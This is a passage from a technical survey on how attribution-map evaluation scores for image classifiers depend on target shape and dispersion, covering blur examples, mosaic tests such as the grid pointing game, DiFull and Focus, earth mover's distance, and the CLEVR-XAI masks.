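| Boundary sides per target pixel | 2 | 0.75 |
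| Mean distance between target pixels | 12 | 23 |

The two blocks are more dispersed than the outline by number of pieces and mean distance, but less dispersed by boundary length. Boundary length also needs care when images differ in resolution, because doubling the resolution of a solid block halves its number of boundary sides per pixel.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared the shapes of attribution maps for video using another measure, contiguity, which is the share of selected cells that have another selected cell next to them. Contiguity detects isolated cells but can't distinguish one large piece from several smaller ones, so it would be 1 for both targets in the table.

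### The same blur on three targets

An invented example shows how much dispersion can change a score when prevalence stays the same. The grid is still 40 × 40 pixels, and the 64 target pixels (π = 0.04) are arranged as one 8 × 8 block away from the edges, as 16 evenly spaced 2 × 2 blocks, or as 64 single pixels spaced 5 apart. The model uses all 64 pixels equally and nothing else. The attribution method finds the right pixels but then blurs the map by replacing each value with the average of the 5 × 5 pixels around it.

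| | One 8 × 8 block | 16 blocks of 2 × 2 | 64 single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary sides per target pixel | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean distance between target pixels | 4.2 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Expected pointing game score | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The mass accuracies follow from the blur's effect on a single row. The blur turns eight equal values in a row into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, up to a constant factor. The eight original positions hold 34 of the total of 40, or 0.85. The blur acts the same way vertically, so the block keeps 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 of the attribution. For a 2 × 2 block, the row becomes 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and the original positions hold 0.4 of the total, which gives 0.16 in two dimensions. A single pixel keeps 0.2 in each direction, or 0.04 overall.

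Rank accuracy falls for a related reason. The compact block loses only its four corner pixels, which rank below 16 pixels just outside its sides. Each scattered 2 × 2 block becomes a plateau of 16 equal-valued pixels, only four of which are in the target. If ties are broken at random, rank accuracy and the pointing game both give 0.25 for the scattered target.

When the target is scattered as single pixels, the blurred patches fit together exactly and cover the image with one constant value. The map is correct but coarse, and it is identical to a map from a method that uses no information about the model. The two maps get the same score under any metric, because the blur has removed all information about position.

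Correcting for prevalence doesn't help either, because all three targets have the same prevalence. The odds ratio still falls from about 62 to 4.6 and then to 1, although the method has the same fault each time.

Boundary length best predicts this loss because a blur moves attribution only a short way, mostly across the target's edges. The last two targets in the table have almost the same mean distance, but mass accuracy falls by a factor of four between them. Similarly, in the earlier pair, the outline has a mass accuracy of 0.22 and the two blocks have 0.60 under the same blur, even though the blocks lie farther apart and form more pieces.

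### Coarse grids and large segments

The blur in the example is about as wide as that in a typical Grad-CAM map. The blur window covers an eighth of the image's width, and a cell in a 7 × 7 grid covers a seventh. *F-CAM* (2021) reports that dilated residual networks, which keep more spatial detail in their late layers, produce finer maps of 28 × 28 cells from an image 224 pixels wide. Each cell still covers 8 × 8 pixels, so pieces only a few pixels wide would lose most of their attribution to the background.

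Maps from earlier layers have finer grids. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that early layers can have grids of 56 × 56 cells, but that their maps are noisier and less specific to the class. The paper's method, RefineCAM, multiplies the map from an early layer by the maps from all later ones, which removes noise where the later maps are low. But if the target's pieces are so close together that the later maps are flat, multiplying by them leaves the early map as noisy as before.

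In a real malaria classifier, the grid was too coarse even for one compact target. The classifier in *MalariAI* (2026) took crops of 64 × 64 pixels, each showing a blood cell with a narrow margin. Its last layer had a grid of only about 2 × 2, and Grad-CAM++ could not separate the blood cell from the margin. When the developers took maps from other layers of the same trained network, only one layer, with a 4 × 4 grid, put clearly more attribution in the blood cell's box than chance. The layer just before it had a grid of the same size but did not, so resolution was not the only cause.

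Methods that switch off whole segments of an image have a similar limit. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same attribution, so a small piece of the target gets the same value as the rest of its segment. This matters less if the segments follow the edges of the pieces. LIME may therefore work better than Grad-CAM on a scattered target with sharp outlines, because Grad-CAM's grid does not depend on the image's content.

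With RISE, the user chooses the size of the covered areas. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) observed that grids with fewer than six cells per side gave stable but coarse maps. Grids with more than twelve gave noisy maps unless he used over 10,000 masks. Replacing the square cells with irregular polygons improved the pointing game score only when the covered areas were large. The gains were greater on images with several objects of the class.

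### Why a ranking may not carry over

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes how plain gradients tend to highlight many isolated pixels, whereas Grad-CAM highlights continuous patches. A benchmark with compact targets therefore favours one kind of error over the other.

Scattering the target can reverse the ranking of two methods. A sharp but noisy method that places half of its attribution evenly on the target and the other half evenly over the whole image has a mass accuracy of 0.52 for all three arrangements. The blurred method scores higher on the single block, with 0.72, but much lower on the 16 small blocks and the 64 single pixels, so a tester who used only compact targets would recommend the wrong method for scattered ones.

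A compact target may widen the gap between methods, as a benchmark of heart recordings illustrates. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested eleven methods on a network that detects two kinds of premature heartbeat. The target was the set of abnormal beats in an eight-second recording, each an unbroken stretch of the signal. They also ran a removal test, comparing how fast the model's output fell when they removed the most relevant parts first versus the least relevant parts first.

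| Method | IoU of the top K | Pointing game | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Grad-CAM's IoU is more than twice that of integrated gradients, but the two methods are nearly equal on the other tests. The shape of the maps probably explains this. When a smooth map like Grad-CAM's peaks inside a beat, the neighbouring points also rank high and mostly lie in the same beat. Integrated gradients can highlight the same beat but rank scattered points above the rest of it. The removal test doesn't show this difference because it removes windows of 16 points at a time.

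Suh and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is the most appropriate of the eleven methods for these recordings. That is reasonable for someone who wants whole beats marked, but the IoU result doesn't establish that Grad-CAM would also score highest if the disease showed up as brief, separate spikes. Map shape can't explain every difference in the table, because LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, also did badly on the removal test. Suh and colleagues note that both perform reasonably well on images.

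### When one piece is enough

Even a perfectly sharp map may leave out part of a scattered target. If an image contains several seals, a classifier may be able to recognise the class from just one. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) uses such an image to distinguish two regions. The smallest region that allows a confident classification on its own contains one seal. The smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification is much larger, because it must include every seal.

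Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of four identical pieces is visible and 0 otherwise. A method that finds the smallest sufficient region marks one piece. Occluding one piece at a time produces an empty map, since the other three pieces keep the output at 1. Shapley values give each piece a quarter of the credit. Each map is correct under its method's own definition.

If a target has four pieces of 16 pixels each in a 1,600-pixel image, the map that marks one piece scores 1 in the pointing game and 1 for mass accuracy. Its recall is only 0.25, and so is its IoU if the selected set is the marked piece. Its rank accuracy is slightly higher, at 0.27, because some target pixels tied at zero are counted among the top-ranked pixels. The Shapley map scores 1 on every measure.

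This kind of redundancy seems common in image classifiers. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes a search for minimal sets of image patches that allow a confident classification. The search found about two such sets per image when the sets could not share a patch, and about five when they could share one. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which a small patch was enough to classify the object, but removing that patch did not lower the network's confidence.

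*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that searches for a small sufficient set of pixels. On photographs of things like a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors, the method's maps concentrated on one or a few of the objects. The paper contrasts this with sensitivity-based methods, which mark all the objects because each one influences the prediction. That contrast holds if the model adds up evidence from every object, but not for the classifier with four pieces.

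A map that marks only one of several objects may reflect either how the model works or a fault in the attribution method. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) treats Grad-CAM's poor localisation of repeated objects as a fault and proposes a remedy. *Multi-scale discriminative Region Discovery for Weakly-Supervised Object Localization* (2019) reports that the remedy still fails on repeated objects, especially small ones. Whether these maps are unfaithful depends on how the classifier combines the objects, which the designer's mask doesn't record. A tester can investigate this by running the model on every combination of the objects, but four objects require 16 versions of the image.

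Some designers decide in advance that omissions shouldn't count as errors. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, argue that a model may use only part of the target, and that a map of that part is equally correct. They recommend mass accuracy because it ignores omissions. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses 1 minus this score, so lower is better.

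Two of the tasks that Clark and colleagues built show when this argument works. In one, images of the first class have a T-shape near the top left and images of the second have an L-shape near the bottom right. The target includes both places, but a model can classify every image by looking at only one of them. In the other task, every image contains both shapes. In one class the shapes are both lighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is lighter and one is darker, so a model needs to look at both. A map that marks only one shape is acceptable in the first task but incomplete in the second, yet it gets a mass accuracy of 1 in both.

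### Earth mover's distance

The scores so far count attribution one pixel outside the target the same as attribution at the far edge of the image. Earth mover's distance (EMD) takes the distance into account. It measures the least work needed to move the map's attribution onto the target, where work is the amount moved times the distance.

To compute it, take absolute attributions and rescale them to add up to 1. Give each of the K target pixels a value of 1/K, so that the target also adds up to 1. Then choose how much attribution f(i, j) to move from each pixel i to each target pixel j, so that all the attribution moves and each target pixel receives exactly 1/K. With d(i, j) as the distance between the two pixels,

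EMD = the smallest possible sum of f(i, j) × d(i, j)

Clark and colleagues divide this by the longest distance in the image and subtract the result from 1, so that a perfect map scores 1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* omits the subtraction, so lower values are better.

EMD comes from image matching, and researchers also use it to test predictions of where people look. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) explains that overlap scores give zero to every map that misses the target completely, however narrowly, whereas EMD gives a near miss a better score than a distant one. A small error in the position of the target therefore has only a small effect on EMD.

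This fixes much of the problem in the blur example. The table gives distances in pixels for the blurred maps and for a map with the same value everywhere. The scores in brackets use the longest distance in the image, 55.2 pixels.

| Target | EMD of the blurred map | EMD of a constant map |
|---|---|---|
| One 8 × 8 block in the centre | under 0.5 (over 0.99) | about 12 (0.78) |
| 16 blocks of 2 × 2 | under 1.6 (over 0.97) | about 3.1 (0.94) |
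| 64 single pixels | 1.9 (0.97) | 1.9 (0.97) |

With EMD, the blurred maps score at least 0.97 on every target, instead of falling from 0.72 to 0.04. But a constant map also scores 0.97 on the most scattered target, because every pixel in the image is near a target pixel. A score of 0.95 would therefore be impressive for the central block but below the constant map's score for the single pixels. EMD raises a coarse map's score on scattered targets without making the map more informative, so testers still need a baseline for each target.

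Maps that favour the centre still have an advantage under EMD. Bylinskii and colleagues compared several simple predictions with the places where 39 people looked in 300 photographs. A constant map had an EMD of 6.35 and a map of the centre had 3.72, where lower is better. The centre map used no information from the photograph, yet its score was close to the 3.48 achieved by using one person's gaze to predict the rest.

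Redundancy is a more serious problem for EMD. Clark and colleagues designed their scores to give omissions less weight, and found that a map of part of a shape got a better EMD score than a map of its outline. This works when the missing part is close to the marked part. Suppose the target is the pair of blocks near opposite corners from the first table, and the model needs only one of them. For a sharp map of one block, computing EMD involves moving half of the attribution 42.5 pixels to the other block. The map's EMD is therefore 21 and its score is 0.61, while a constant map scores at least 0.67.

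*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) counts a map as correct if it highlights any subset of the target and nothing outside it, but measures performance with rank accuracy and EMD. Both scores can fall when a map marks only part of the target. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add mass accuracy to address it.

EMD also takes a lot of computation. In a 224 × 224 image with 2,000 target pixels, attribution could move between about 100 million pairs of pixels.

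### Tolerance margins

A simpler way to allow for small position errors is to add a margin around the target. *There and Back Again* (2020) describes a version of the pointing game in which a peak counts as a hit if it lies within 15 pixels of the object. The margin compensates for errors from enlarging a coarse map to the size of the image.

A margin around the target raises the chance of a random hit, and the increase is larger for scattered targets because every piece gets its own margin. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a target of 20 × 20 pixels fills 0.8% of the area. A margin of 15 pixels raises the chance of a random hit to 4.6%. If the same target area is split into four blocks of 10 × 10 pixels, placed far apart, the same margin raises the chance to 11%.

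In the blur example, a margin of two pixels in every direction raises the chance value from 0.04 to 0.09 for the single block and to 0.36 for the 16 small blocks. For the 64 single pixels it rises to 1, because the enlarged target covers the whole image and no map can miss it. A tester who uses a margin should therefore compute the chance value from the enlarged target.

Scoring can also use a margin to sort errors by type while still counting all of them. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) does this for software that outlines brain lesions. The paper groups wrongly marked voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, into connected pieces. A piece within 2 millimetres of a real lesion counts as an extension of the lesion's boundary, and one farther away counts as a separate false blob. Applied to attribution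 maps, the same split would show whether attribution outside the target comes from blur or from another part of the image.

### Scoring each piece separately

Calculating recall over all target pixels together gives most weight to the largest pieces. Suppose a target of 64 pixels consists of one 7 × 7 block and 15 single pixels. A map that selects the whole block and nothing else finds 49 of the 64 pixels, a recall of 0.77. Its recall averaged over the pieces is only 0.06, because it finds one of the 16.

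Researchers who test tumour-outlining software face the same problem. *Every Component Counts* (2024) argues that pooled scores favour large tumours even where size is unrelated to medical importance. It proposes matching each marked area to the nearest tumour, scoring each tumour locally and weighting all tumours equally. For attribution maps, this would reveal a method that finds the large pieces of a target and misses the small ones.

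Scoring by piece requires decisions that can change the result. *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS-METS) Challenge 2023* (2023), a competition on tumours that have spread to the brain, counted voxels as connected if they touched even at a corner. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* required a shared face, which can split one lesion into several. The competition's organisers also expanded lesions by one voxel to join nearby fragments, ignored lesions smaller than two voxels, and set penalties for missed lesions and false detections. A panel of radiologists chose the expansion and the size limit. A larger expansion could have merged small tumours that were separate.

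An attribution map has no separate pieces until the tester selects some pixels, so the tester must also decide which pixels to select. If any overlap counts as finding a piece, larger pieces are easier to find by luck. A random selection of 4% of the pixels touches a single-pixel piece 4% of the time, a 2 × 2 block 15% of the time and an 8 × 8 block 93% of the time. Selecting the whole image would find every piece, so the tester also has to penalise selected pixels outside the target.

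Weighting every piece equally also assumes that the model should use every piece. For the classifier that needs only one of the four pieces, the map that marks a single piece again scores 0.25, and a method that spreads its marks over all four pieces gets a higher score even if it describes the model no better.

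## Mosaics of several images

A tester can fix the size and shape of the target region by joining several photographs into one image and treating one of them as the target. This needs only a class label for each photograph, not an outline of the object. The best-known test of this kind is the grid pointing game. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) introduced it to compare the maps of a new type of network with those of existing attribution methods.

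### The grid pointing game

The test works as follows:

1. Collect photographs that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence.
2. Join n × n of them, all from different classes, into one grid.
3. Choose one of the classes and compute an attribution map of the whole grid for that class.
4. Set negative attributions to zero, then divide the sum in the class's own cell by the sum over the grid.
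5. Repeat for the other classes in the grid and average the results.

The score is a form of mass accuracy, so despite its name it does not depend on where the map peaks. Its chance value is the prevalence, 1/n², which is 0.11 for the 3 × 3 grids that Böhle and colleagues used and 0.25 for a 2 × 2 grid. The first step matters because a map can highlight a photograph for its class only if the network classifies that photograph correctly when it is shown alone.

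Every target is a single square with the same prevalence, so neither size nor scatter can explain why one grid scores higher than another. The last step also controls for position. A map that always highlights the middle of the grid, or every sharp edge, whichever class the tester chooses, scores exactly 1/n² on average, no better than noise, because the shares of attribution in the n² cells add up to 1.

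The test does not measure where the attribution falls inside the cell. A map that marks the sky above a bird scores as well as one that marks the bird. The test also penalizes coarse maps only lightly, because the target is so large. In a 2 × 2 grid of photographs 224 pixels wide, a blur 64 pixels wide would move only about 7% of an evenly marked cell's attribution into the other cells.

### Evidence in the other cells

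The grid pointing game assumes that only one cell contains evidence for the chosen class. However, a standard convolutional network processes the whole grid and averages the results from all positions into one score per class, so any cell can affect any class's score. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives an example with two kinds of dog in opposite corners. The network classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, features of the second dog influenced the score for the first dog's class. An attribution map that marks both dogs loses points even though it correctly shows what influenced the score.

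Choosing only confident predictions does not solve this, because confidence depends on the difference between class scores. Suppose the network gives a photograph of the second dog a score of 20 for its own class, 12 for the first dog's class and about 0 for every other class. The network's confidence is 0.9997, yet the photograph contains a lot of evidence for the first dog's class.

### DiFull and DiPart

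Rao and colleagues rule out this influence by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores. The score for the top-left class depends only on the top-left photograph, so any attribution elsewhere is certainly wrong.

DiPart is a less artificial version in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid and only the heads are separate. A head can therefore still respond to pixels just outside its cell, as far as the layers' receptive field reaches. Most methods scored about the same on both tests.

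Both tests use 2 × 2 grids with the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. Only one of those two photographs can affect the head being explained. A method that highlights everything resembling the class would mark both, and would score about 0.5 if it divided its attribution evenly between them.

The 2022 experiments used the networks VGG11 and ResNet18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended them to seven convolutional networks and twelve attribution methods in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. For each method and test, they computed 2,000 maps from ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 0.99 confidence.

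Methods that pass gradients back to the input, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, scored a perfect 1 on DiFull. This follows almost directly from the design, because changing a pixel that has no connection to a class score leaves the score unchanged, so the pixel's gradient is zero. A method that filled the correct cell with random positive numbers and left the others at zero would also score 1. On the ordinary grid pointing game, most of the gradient methods scored close to chance at the input. Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse sanity check that a faithful method must pass but that cannot show whether the attributions inside the cell are right.

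On DiFull, Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. It gives each grid of activations a single weight, which applies at every position, including those in the disconnected photograph. Layer-CAM avoids this error by using a separate weight for each position. Rao and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM can be unfaithful, which matters for models that treat some positions differently from others. In an ordinary network that averages over all positions, both photographs would contribute to the score, so Grad-CAM would be right to mark both.

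RISE also did poorly. It gives credit to a disconnected pixel whenever a random mask leaves that pixel visible together with useful pixels in the target cell.

Relevance propagation (LRP) scored close to 1 on DiFull, but Rao and colleagues show that this depends on how the network is written. They added a layer with two extra neurons, one holding the sum of the activations from the disconnected cells and the other holding minus that sum. The two cancel, so the network's output stays the same. However, the version of LRP in their main tests passes relevance only through positive contributions, and nearly all the attribution moved to the disconnected cells.

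### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the final step, from the last convolutional layer's features to the class score, while integrated gradients usually explains the whole network, starting from the pixels. Rao and colleagues argue that this difference makes the usual comparison unfair, so they applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the final convolutional layer.

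At the final layer, integrated gradients and input × gradient, which multiplies each value by its gradient, scored about as well as Grad-CAM on the grid pointing game. Grad-CAM's median score was below chance when it was applied at the input of VGG19. Much of its usual advantage therefore comes from the layer where it is applied. Scores for these methods improved towards the final layer in all seven networks.

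LRP scored well at every depth, but only with suitable settings. One setting, γ, controls how much extra weight positive contributions receive. LRP localised poorly at the input when γ was 0.01 or below, and well at higher values. Rao and colleagues suggest that favouring positive contributions preserves the signs of the final layer's attributions on the way back to the pixels. The input map would then localise well mainly because the final layer does, and would leave out some of what the earlier layers compute.

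The coarseness of final-layer maps costs little on targets this large, so these results may not carry over to small or scattered ones.

### The gain from smoothing

Rao and colleagues also improved some of the input-level maps by blurring them. On VGG11 and VGG19, integrated gradients maps blurred with a window 257 pixels wide scored higher on the grid pointing game than Grad-CAM at the final layer.

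An invented example shows how blurring can raise the score so much. In the target cell, half of the pixels have an attribution of 5 and half have −4. In the other three cells, half have 4 and half have −5. If only positive values count, the target holds 5/17 of the total, a score of 0.29. If the tester blurs the map first, positive and negative values cancel, leaving about 0.5 throughout the target and −0.5 elsewhere. Setting negative values to zero then gives a score close to 1. The score without blurring is lower because it discards the negative values, which also carry information about the class.

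This agrees with what Rao and colleagues saw in maps from VGG networks, where blurring separated positive attributions in the target cell from negative ones outside it. They also checked whether the blurred maps scored well on the same images as Grad-CAM at the final layer. The table shows the rank correlation between the two methods' scores at different blur widths, in pixels.

| Blurred method and network | No blur | 17 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
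|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Input × gradient, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input × gradient, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Blurring barely improved input × gradient on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues blame batch normalisation, which centres values on zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they tested VGG networks with batch normalisation, wider blurs again brought no systematic improvement.

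The blur that scored best on the grid pointing game was wider than a whole cell, so it works only because the targets are large and compact. Even on these grids, it slightly lowered the DiFull scores by spreading attribution across cell borders.

### Focus: two cells of the same class

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) uses 2 × 2 mosaics in which two cells show the target class and two show other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the two target cells. Prevalence and the chance score are both 0.5. A map with a contrast of 10 would score 0.91 on these mosaics, but with only one target cell it would score 0.77 on a 2 × 2 grid and 0.56 on a 3 × 3 grid. Rao and colleagues found lower scores on 3 × 3 grids than on 2 × 2 grids and explained this by the harder task, but the lower prevalence alone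 would have reduced the scores.

The two target cells can form one block or lie diagonally opposite each other, so the design can also vary scatter. Arias-Duart and colleagues tested all six arrangements with Grad-CAM, using 2,812 mosaics of cat and dog photographs for each. Scores tended to be higher when the two cat photographs were side by side or one above the other. They suggest that attribution spilling over the borders may be part of the reason. Diagonal cells share twice as much border with the other photographs as adjacent cells do. If attribution were spread evenly over the target, the 64-pixel blur from earlier would leave 0.93 of it inside diagonal cells and 0.96 inside adjacent ones. Spillover cannot explain why scores were highest with both cats in the top row. In the main experiments, they placed the photographs at random, so the averages mix compact and split targets.

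As a check, they replaced the trained network's weights with random ones, and Grad-CAM's mean Focus fell from 0.94 to 0.49. They then compared six methods on three networks. These are the results for VGG16:

| Method | Cats and dogs | Indoor scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| LRP | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
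| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.97 | not tested | not tested |

Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are almost random with respect to the class. The smoothing experiments cast doubt on that conclusion for integrated gradients, since a map can contain clear information about the class even when its positive values alone are spread almost evenly. Grad-CAM also had the advantage of starting from the last convolutional layer.

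They acknowledge that other cells may contain evidence for the target class, and use this to look for biases in the model. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM's Focus for the peacock class was 0.82. In another it was 0.49, and some of the attribution fell on the round plate on an iguana's jaw, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. This is a plausible finding about the model, but it depends on trusting Grad-CAM, because a low Focus could come from either a biased model or an inaccurate map.

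Like other forms of mass accuracy, Focus ignores omissions, so a map that marks only one of the two target cells still scores 1.

### Adding negative attributions and testing reliability

Focus ignores negative attributions, although a method may use them to mark evidence against a class. Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023), in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, proposed scoring maps with the same measures that people use for classifiers. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended the set of measures and tested their reliability. Positive attribution should fall in the target cells and negative attribution in the others. Focus corresponds to precision, and three of the further scores are:

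- sensitivity, the share of the attribution in the target cells that is positive
- specificity, the share of the attribution in the other cells that is negative
- accuracy, the share of all attribution that has the right sign for its cell

Fresz and colleagues first tested whether different mosaics rank the methods in the same order. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if all the rankings agree and about 0 if they are random. Some mosaics combined cats with sports cars, others combined two similar breeds of mountain dog, and others combined random ImageNet classes. The table shows α on ResNet50 for the four methods that produce negative values: integrated gradients, LRP, SHAP and B-cos, a type of network that supplies its own maps.

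| Score | Cats and cars | ImageNet | Mountain dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (Focus) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.96 |

With all eight methods included, the α for precision on ImageNet was 0.71 on ResNet50 and 0.56 on VGG11. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the scores are reliable in most cases and can help users choose a method for a particular model and dataset. They consider the higher reliability of the added scores a benefit.

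The results for the mountain dogs suggest another explanation. The network can barely tell the two breeds apart, so there is little correct localisation to measure, yet the rankings by sensitivity and specificity are almost identical from one mosaic to the next. A map in which 90% of the attribution is positive in every cell has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1, although it does not distinguish between the cells. B-cos produces hardly any negative values, so its mix of signs alone can give it a consistent rank on these two scores. Precision and accuracy are 0.5 for any map with the same mix in every cell, and their reliability drops sharply on the mountain dogs, as we would expect. Fresz and colleagues note the imbalance of signs and warn that a reliable score may still measure the wrong thing.

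They also tested whether different methods score low on the same mosaics. For cats and cars, the highest rank correlation between two methods' precision scores was 0.54, and most were close to zero. For the mountain dogs, some correlations were close to 1. This pattern would make sense if low scores came mainly from the individual methods when the classes are easy to separate, and from the model when they are not.

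No method did well on every score. LIME had the best mean precision on ResNet50 but the fifth best on VGG11. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel in the right cell.

When Fresz and colleagues ran ResNet50 on the mosaics of cats and cars, its top prediction was "tabby" for 27% of them, "sports car" for 17.5%, and some other class for more than half. Some of those other predictions may be similar ImageNet classes, such as other kinds of cat, but the tester is often explaining a class that was not the network's top prediction. This raises doubt about Arias-Duart and colleagues' argument that a mosaic stays close to the training data because only the borders between photographs are unusual.

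### Later uses

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to text by joining sentences from different classes, and compares six methods on three classification tasks. Integrated gradients was the best overall in faithfulness and in how little computation it needed, although it had scored close to chance on many of the image mosaics.

The original tests are still used for images. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes Focus, and *How to Probe* (2025) uses the original grid pointing formula on 2 × 2 ImageNet grids. *DAVE* (2026) uses the grid pointing game to test an attribution method for vision transformers, a type of model that Rao and colleagues had left for future work. The problem of evidence in other cells is at least as serious in these models, because attention lets each part of the image use information from every other part.

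Recent work on the ordinary pointing game has also found that methods differ less under more equal conditions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that averaging every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels before finding the peak brings the leading methods' scores closer together. It also finds that Quantus gives an unfair advantage to methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which give whole segments the same value. Quantus counts a hit if any pixel tied for the highest attribution lies in the target, and these methods can have thousands of tied pixels. Choosing one tied pixel at random removes most of LIME and KernelSHAP's advantage.

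## Rendered scenes with questions

A mosaic provides one target for each class in it. Asking different questions about a single image also provides several targets. A network that can answer both "What colour is the small sphere?" and "What is the large cube made of?" should rely on a different object for each question, and an accurate attribution map should change accordingly.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a benchmark on this idea in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. The benchmark extends *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of computer-drawn scenes and questions for testing visual reasoning. Each scene has three to ten objects on a plain grey surface. Each object has one of three shapes, two sizes, two materials (metal or rubber) and eight colours. The objects are placed randomly and often partly hide each other.

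Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 new scenes with 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones. They then rendered each scene a second time, with the lights off and every object in a different colour, to get the objects' exact outlines.

### From a question to a target region

Each question comes with a program, a series of steps that leads from the scene to the answer. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program starts with all the objects and keeps only the small ones, then the cyan ones, then the spheres. It checks that exactly one object remains and looks up its material. That object is the target, and every simple question has a single target.

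Complex questions involve several objects. The dataset's web page, *CLEVR-XAI*, gives the example "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" In a scene that Arras and colleagues describe, the steps are as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with the scene | all objects |
| Keep the shiny objects | several, including a small brown sphere and a large purple cylinder |
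| Keep the spheres | the small brown sphere |
| Check that only one remains | the small brown sphere |
| Find other objects of the same size | a small grey cube, a small purple cylinder and a small cyan cube |
| Check whether there are any | yes |

It is not obvious which of these objects belong in the target, so Arras and colleagues provide four masks:

- The unique mask contains every object that the program has to single out, here the brown sphere.
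- The first non-empty mask adds the last set of objects found before the answer, here the other three small objects.
- The union mask contains the objects from every step after the first, which adds the large purple cylinder.
- The all-objects mask contains everything except the background.

A hypothetical attribution map shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the network answers "yes" after finding the brown sphere and the cyan cube, and the map divides its attribution evenly between them. The image is 128 × 128 pixels. Each small object fills 200 pixels and each large one fills 700, close to the dataset's averages. The scene also contains two large rubber objects.

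| Mask | Objects | Prevalence | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1 | 1.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First non-empty | 4 | 4.9% | 1 | 0.51 |
| Union | 5 | 9.2% | 1 | 0.32 |
| All objects | 7 | 17.7% | 1 | 0.27 |

The map is exactly right about the network in every row. Mass accuracy can only rise as the mask grows, because a larger mask still contains everything in the smaller one. Rank accuracy can fall, because it counts more pixels as the mask grows and this map has only 400 nonzero pixels.

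In the real dataset, the masks also differ in prevalence and dispersion. The single target of a simple question fills 2.6% of the image on average. For complex questions, average prevalence rises from 5.1% for the unique mask to 16.2% for all objects, and the average number of objects from 2.0 to 6.5. The average area per object stays a little over 400 pixels, so the larger masks have more pieces, spread more widely, but not smaller ones. Blurring should therefore move about as much attribution per object outside each mask, except where it spills onto a neighbouring object that the larger mask includes.

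### The network and the tuned methods

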